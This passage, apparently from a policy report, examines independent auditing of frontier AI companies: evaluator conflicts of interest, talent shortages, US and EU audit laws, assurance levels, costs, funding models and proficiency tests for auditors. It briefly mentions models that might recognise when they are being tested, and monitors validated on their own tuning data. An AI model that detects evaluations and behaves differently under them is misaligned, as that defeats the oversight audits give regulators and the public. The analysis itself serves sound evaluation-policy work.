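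Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judging models. Both points are fair, but the second is a reason to disclose and manage such ties.

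AEF-1 excludes evaluators who hold shares in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does. The rule would not cover a relative's seat on a non-profit board, because that is not a shareholding. Bak-Coleman finds other gaps in the standard. For example, an evaluator must disclose if a competitor of the tested company owns part of the evaluator, but the standard does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator.

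### Careers in both directions

Some of the best-known outside evaluators learned the work while working for a developer. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, left OpenAI in 2022, and Brundage also came from OpenAI. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, gives the example of Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. Hedley now runs Guidelight, one of the organisations Bak-Coleman examines in the AI Evaluator Forum's network.

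Others have moved from evaluators to developers. Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, two of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, had both worked for outside evaluators before joining the company. People also move between evaluators and related businesses. Rajiv Dattani was METR's chief operating officer and a founding adviser at Transluce. He sits on METR's board, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists his affiliation as the AI Underwriting Company, which helps to fund AVERI.

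These cases are few, and several come from a critic who was looking for ties, so they can't show which direction is more common. But they suggest that working for a developer has been at least as important as structured access in training the field's leaders. A company can also hire away an evaluator whom donors or taxpayers paid to train. Outside scrutiny then keeps some of the benefit, because the evaluator understands what reviewers need.

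Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and evaluators, in either direction. With a pool of only a few dozen people, a general ban on recent employees would significantly reduce the number of available evaluators. A rule that kept a former Anthropic employee off reviews of Anthropic for two years would reduce it much less, since that person could still examine OpenAI or Google.

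### Too few experts, or too little access?

In a 2024 online discussion, an Anthropic employee argued that no third party could yet perform the serious audits of frontier developers that critics were demanding. A METR employee agreed that METR was short of capacity and could not promise to evaluate every leading company's models at short notice. But the employee thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger constraint, especially on work that took little of METR's time.

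Both sides could cite *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, in which METR says it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. METR describes its early work as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight. The statement supports the claim that no audit had taken place, but it does not show that METR would have failed if a company had given it what it needed.

Later events mostly support what METR's employee said about 2024. The employee's examples of light work included going through a checklist with a company and having someone from METR observe from inside it. Starting in October 2025, METR did both at Anthropic, and both exposed real problems. Neither job took many people, so Anthropic could probably have allowed something similar earlier. But METR had more than a year to improve in the meantime, so the Anthropic employee may have been partly right about METR's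 skill in 2024.

By late 2026 the shortage of people had become much more serious. Barnes said METR could already raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of talent, even though it advertised salaries of up to $503,000 a year. METR also declined to review Anthropic's sections on chemical and biological weapons because it lacked the expertise. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier, who says very few people can answer the technical and governance questions an audit raises.

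Access still matters, as Apollo found when OpenAI narrowed its pilot. But Anthropic and OpenAI gave several groups access within about two months, and training a reviewer takes longer than that. If every frontier developer offered METR the terms it has at Anthropic, METR would have to refuse some of them.

### Widening the pool

The shortage looks less severe if audit teams include people other than AI researchers. Interviewees in Groves and colleagues' study agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that these skills are split between professional auditors, who know how to gather evidence and take responsibility for a written opinion, and AI specialists, who know how models fail, and that the two groups seldom work together.

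METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey shows why the first group would be useful. A good survey statistician could have found many of the same faults without knowing how to train a language model. An experienced auditor could check whether staff respond to alerts. AI specialists would then have more time for questions only they can answer, such as whether a model could have recognised a test.

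Large assurance firms want some of this work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and her own firm sells accredited AI assurance. Such firms can hire faster than METR and have experience with confidential records. But a firm that has certified thousands of companies' security procedures may be unable to tell whether a sabotage test is any good, and its clients may not notice. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that outsiders cannot tell whether a company can do this work.

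### What the laws require

American legislators often use the term "independent verification organisations", or IVOs, for the bodies they want. The laws and bills differ in whether they require audits and how often.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | In law since July 2026 | Annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | In law since September 2026 | A state designation for IVOs; no company has to use one |
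| Connecticut HB 5222 | In law since May 2026 | A voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs |
| EU Code of Practice | In use; companies choose to sign | Qualified independent evaluators in specified situations |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Assessments of very large frontier developers every six months |
| Mass Wins Act, Massachusetts | In negotiation in mid-November 2026 | Annual compliance audits, and risk evaluations about every four months |

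Illinois has created the firmest demand for auditors, but its audits are fairly light because, as Irwin explains, they measure companies against their own promises. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests in its safety policy without judging whether the policy is good enough. The FRONTIER AI Act would require that judgment for the largest developers, but Irwin expects the bill to fail in the current Congress.

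Illinois requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law does not name an authority to designate them. The developer will therefore choose an auditor it considers competent, and a dispute may arise only after the audit. Groves and colleagues would call this a second-party audit because the auditor has a contract with the company under review. They reserve "third-party" for reviewers without such a contract, though they admit the line is often unclear. By that definition, even METR's reviews under non-disclosure agreements might not count as third-party.

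California started with designation, for which an organisation applies to the state by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. A separate law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Governor Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether California should require evaluators inside the most advanced companies. Such a requirement would need far more people than designation does.

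In Europe, the think tank interface has urged the EU's AI Office and member states to fund a market of outside assessors so that capacity keeps up with demand. The same few organisations are likely to receive requests from both sides of the Atlantic. If regulators agreed on what an audit had to cover, one audit could satisfy several laws and save these organisations a great deal of time.

A law can also produce many audits that achieve little. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. If Illinois developers write vague promises, their auditors could truthfully report every year that the developers fully complied.

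### Four levels of assurance

The number of auditors a law needs depends on how confident they must be in their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. These differ from Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which describe how deeply an evaluator can examine a model.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described this level as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues set this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

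At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors make fewer assumptions than at lower levels and examine all relevant systems and procedures. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judged both levels infeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons, and called for research and trials.

METR's first review of Anthropic fits AAL-1 fairly well, because METR had to take much on trust. Its November 2026 review went deeper but covered only one area of risk. An AAL-2 audit would need to go as deep across the whole company, including its information security, and no published review of a frontier developer has done that.

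An audit's conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding when an assumption no longer holds, for example after a new release. A yearly audit could be outdated within weeks, so higher assurance requires some continuous monitoring as well as deeper investigation.

### An illustration of the demand

Suppose, as an illustration, that a law covers eight developers and each needs an annual audit that takes six people four months. Each audit takes 24 person-months, or two person-years, so all eight take 16 person-years of work a year. The table shows how this total changes with the depth and frequency of the audits.

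| Audit of each developer | Person-years per developer | Person-years for eight |
|---|---|---|
| Three people for two months, once a year | 0.5 | 4 |
| Six people for four months, once a year | 2 | 16 |
| The same audit every six months | 4 | 32 |
| The same audit every four months, or a permanent team of six | 6 | 48 |
| A permanent team of twelve | 12 | 96 |

The second row seems realistic for a thorough annual audit. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic used about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction. Giving each category as much time as METR spent on one question would take a little over two person-years per developer.

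Audits require more people than person-years, because reviewers also have to learn about new models, improve their methods and take holidays. If they spend half their time on audits, 16 person-years of auditing require 32 people, and 48 require 96.

A few dozen experienced reviewers could therefore thoroughly audit eight developers each year, but only by giving up most of their other work. They could not provide a permanent team of six for each developer. Illinois' compliance audits look feasible by 2028, particularly if ordinary auditors do much of the checking. The proposals in Congress and Massachusetts would probably be feasible only if the pool of reviewers grew several times over or the reviews were much shallower than the illustration assumes.

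Money is a smaller obstacle. AVERI's target budget comes to about $464,000 per person-year, including overheads. At that rate, 16 person-years would cost about $7.4 million, and 48 would cost about $22 million. Real audits might cost more, because using models heavily, as METR did at OpenAI, is expensive. But even several times these sums would be small for companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing.

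More staff would not solve every problem either. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If models can recognise a test, having more people run it would mostly produce more unreliable results.

### Separating who pays from who evaluates

Kalkar and colleagues warn against letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had reason to be generous. The AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators working inside a company have no other significant business with it and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture seems hard to reconcile with the first condition, given the size of their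 partnership.

Evaluators funded by donations don't need payment from the companies they review. METR has grown quickly this way, but donors can lose interest or have their own stakes in AI. AVERI's donors include current and former employees of frontier companies, though not executives. Brundage defends these gifts by arguing that such people know what goes wrong inside the companies and want more accountability. That may well be true, but accepting their money makes AVERI's independence harder to explain to a sceptic.

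Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund. Each might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Even a $10 million contribution would cover all eight annual audits in the illustration. But the fund is voluntary, so a developer that disliked an assessor could stop paying.

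Kalkar and colleagues would make a similar fund compulsory, modeled on the American board that oversees public companies' auditors and collects a fee required by law. A fund administrator would assign evaluators under published rules and pay them as they complete agreed stages of work. A developer could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not name a replacement. The fund would reserve part of its money for repeat evaluations, which neither the funders nor the first evaluator could block. This proposal comes closest to the Gujarat reforms, which combined random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements.

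A compulsory fund looks like the best of these designs for mandatory audits, but it would take years to set up because the fund administrator and most of the bodies around it don't exist yet. Two of the paper's authors, who support the fund, have a stake in it because they work at Humane Intelligence PBC, an evaluation company that might receive work from it. The fund would also need legal powers over access, since money alone can't secure it.

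The Federation of American Scientists proposes a single clearinghouse for accreditation and funding. That would be simpler to create, but it would give one organisation a lot of influence over who works in the field. Kalkar and colleagues would instead govern the fund separately from the body that decides who qualifies.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin they were drafting a bill under which the government would do some of the evaluating while private organisations grew. Mandatory audits could start sooner that way, but government institutes would hire from the same small pool of evaluators.

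### Testing the evaluators

Until some form of certification exists, developers and regulators have to judge evaluators by reputation, which favours the groups that already have access. Brundage and colleagues recommend tiered accreditation with endorsements for particular specialities, and a body that can withdraw accreditation. Groves and colleagues also favour separate tracks for different skills. Their interviewees disagreed about who should issue certificates, and warned that certification alone would not make audits effective.

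Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests modelled on those in forensic science, where laboratories analyse samples for which the testers already know the correct results. Some tests would be hidden in routine work so that evaluators could not make a special effort on them. An independent provider would run the tests, and certificates would need to be renewed.

Examiners could test AI auditors with invented safety reports that contain planted faults. For example, the logs might leave out a whole system, the developer might have tested a monitor on the same cases it had used to tune it, or a survey might group a 1 per cent risk with a 40 per cent risk. Examiners would score candidates on the faults they found and on any false alarms. Some of the reports would need to be sound, so that candidates didn't learn to object every time.

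Such a test would measure the ability to judge a safety argument much more directly than a list of jailbreaks does. It could also help show whether structured access creates expertise. Researchers could compare people who had spent a year in an access programme with similar people who had worked on open models or in ordinary auditing. Ideally, they would also test both groups beforehand, because developers tend to choose people who are already skilled.

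Candidates could only score points on this test for faults that the examiners thought to plant, so a network with shared blind spots could write a test that its own members pass easily. Examiners from medicine, aviation or accounting would reduce this problem. The test also can't show whether someone who spots a fault in an invented report would publish a similar finding about a company that might not invite them back.
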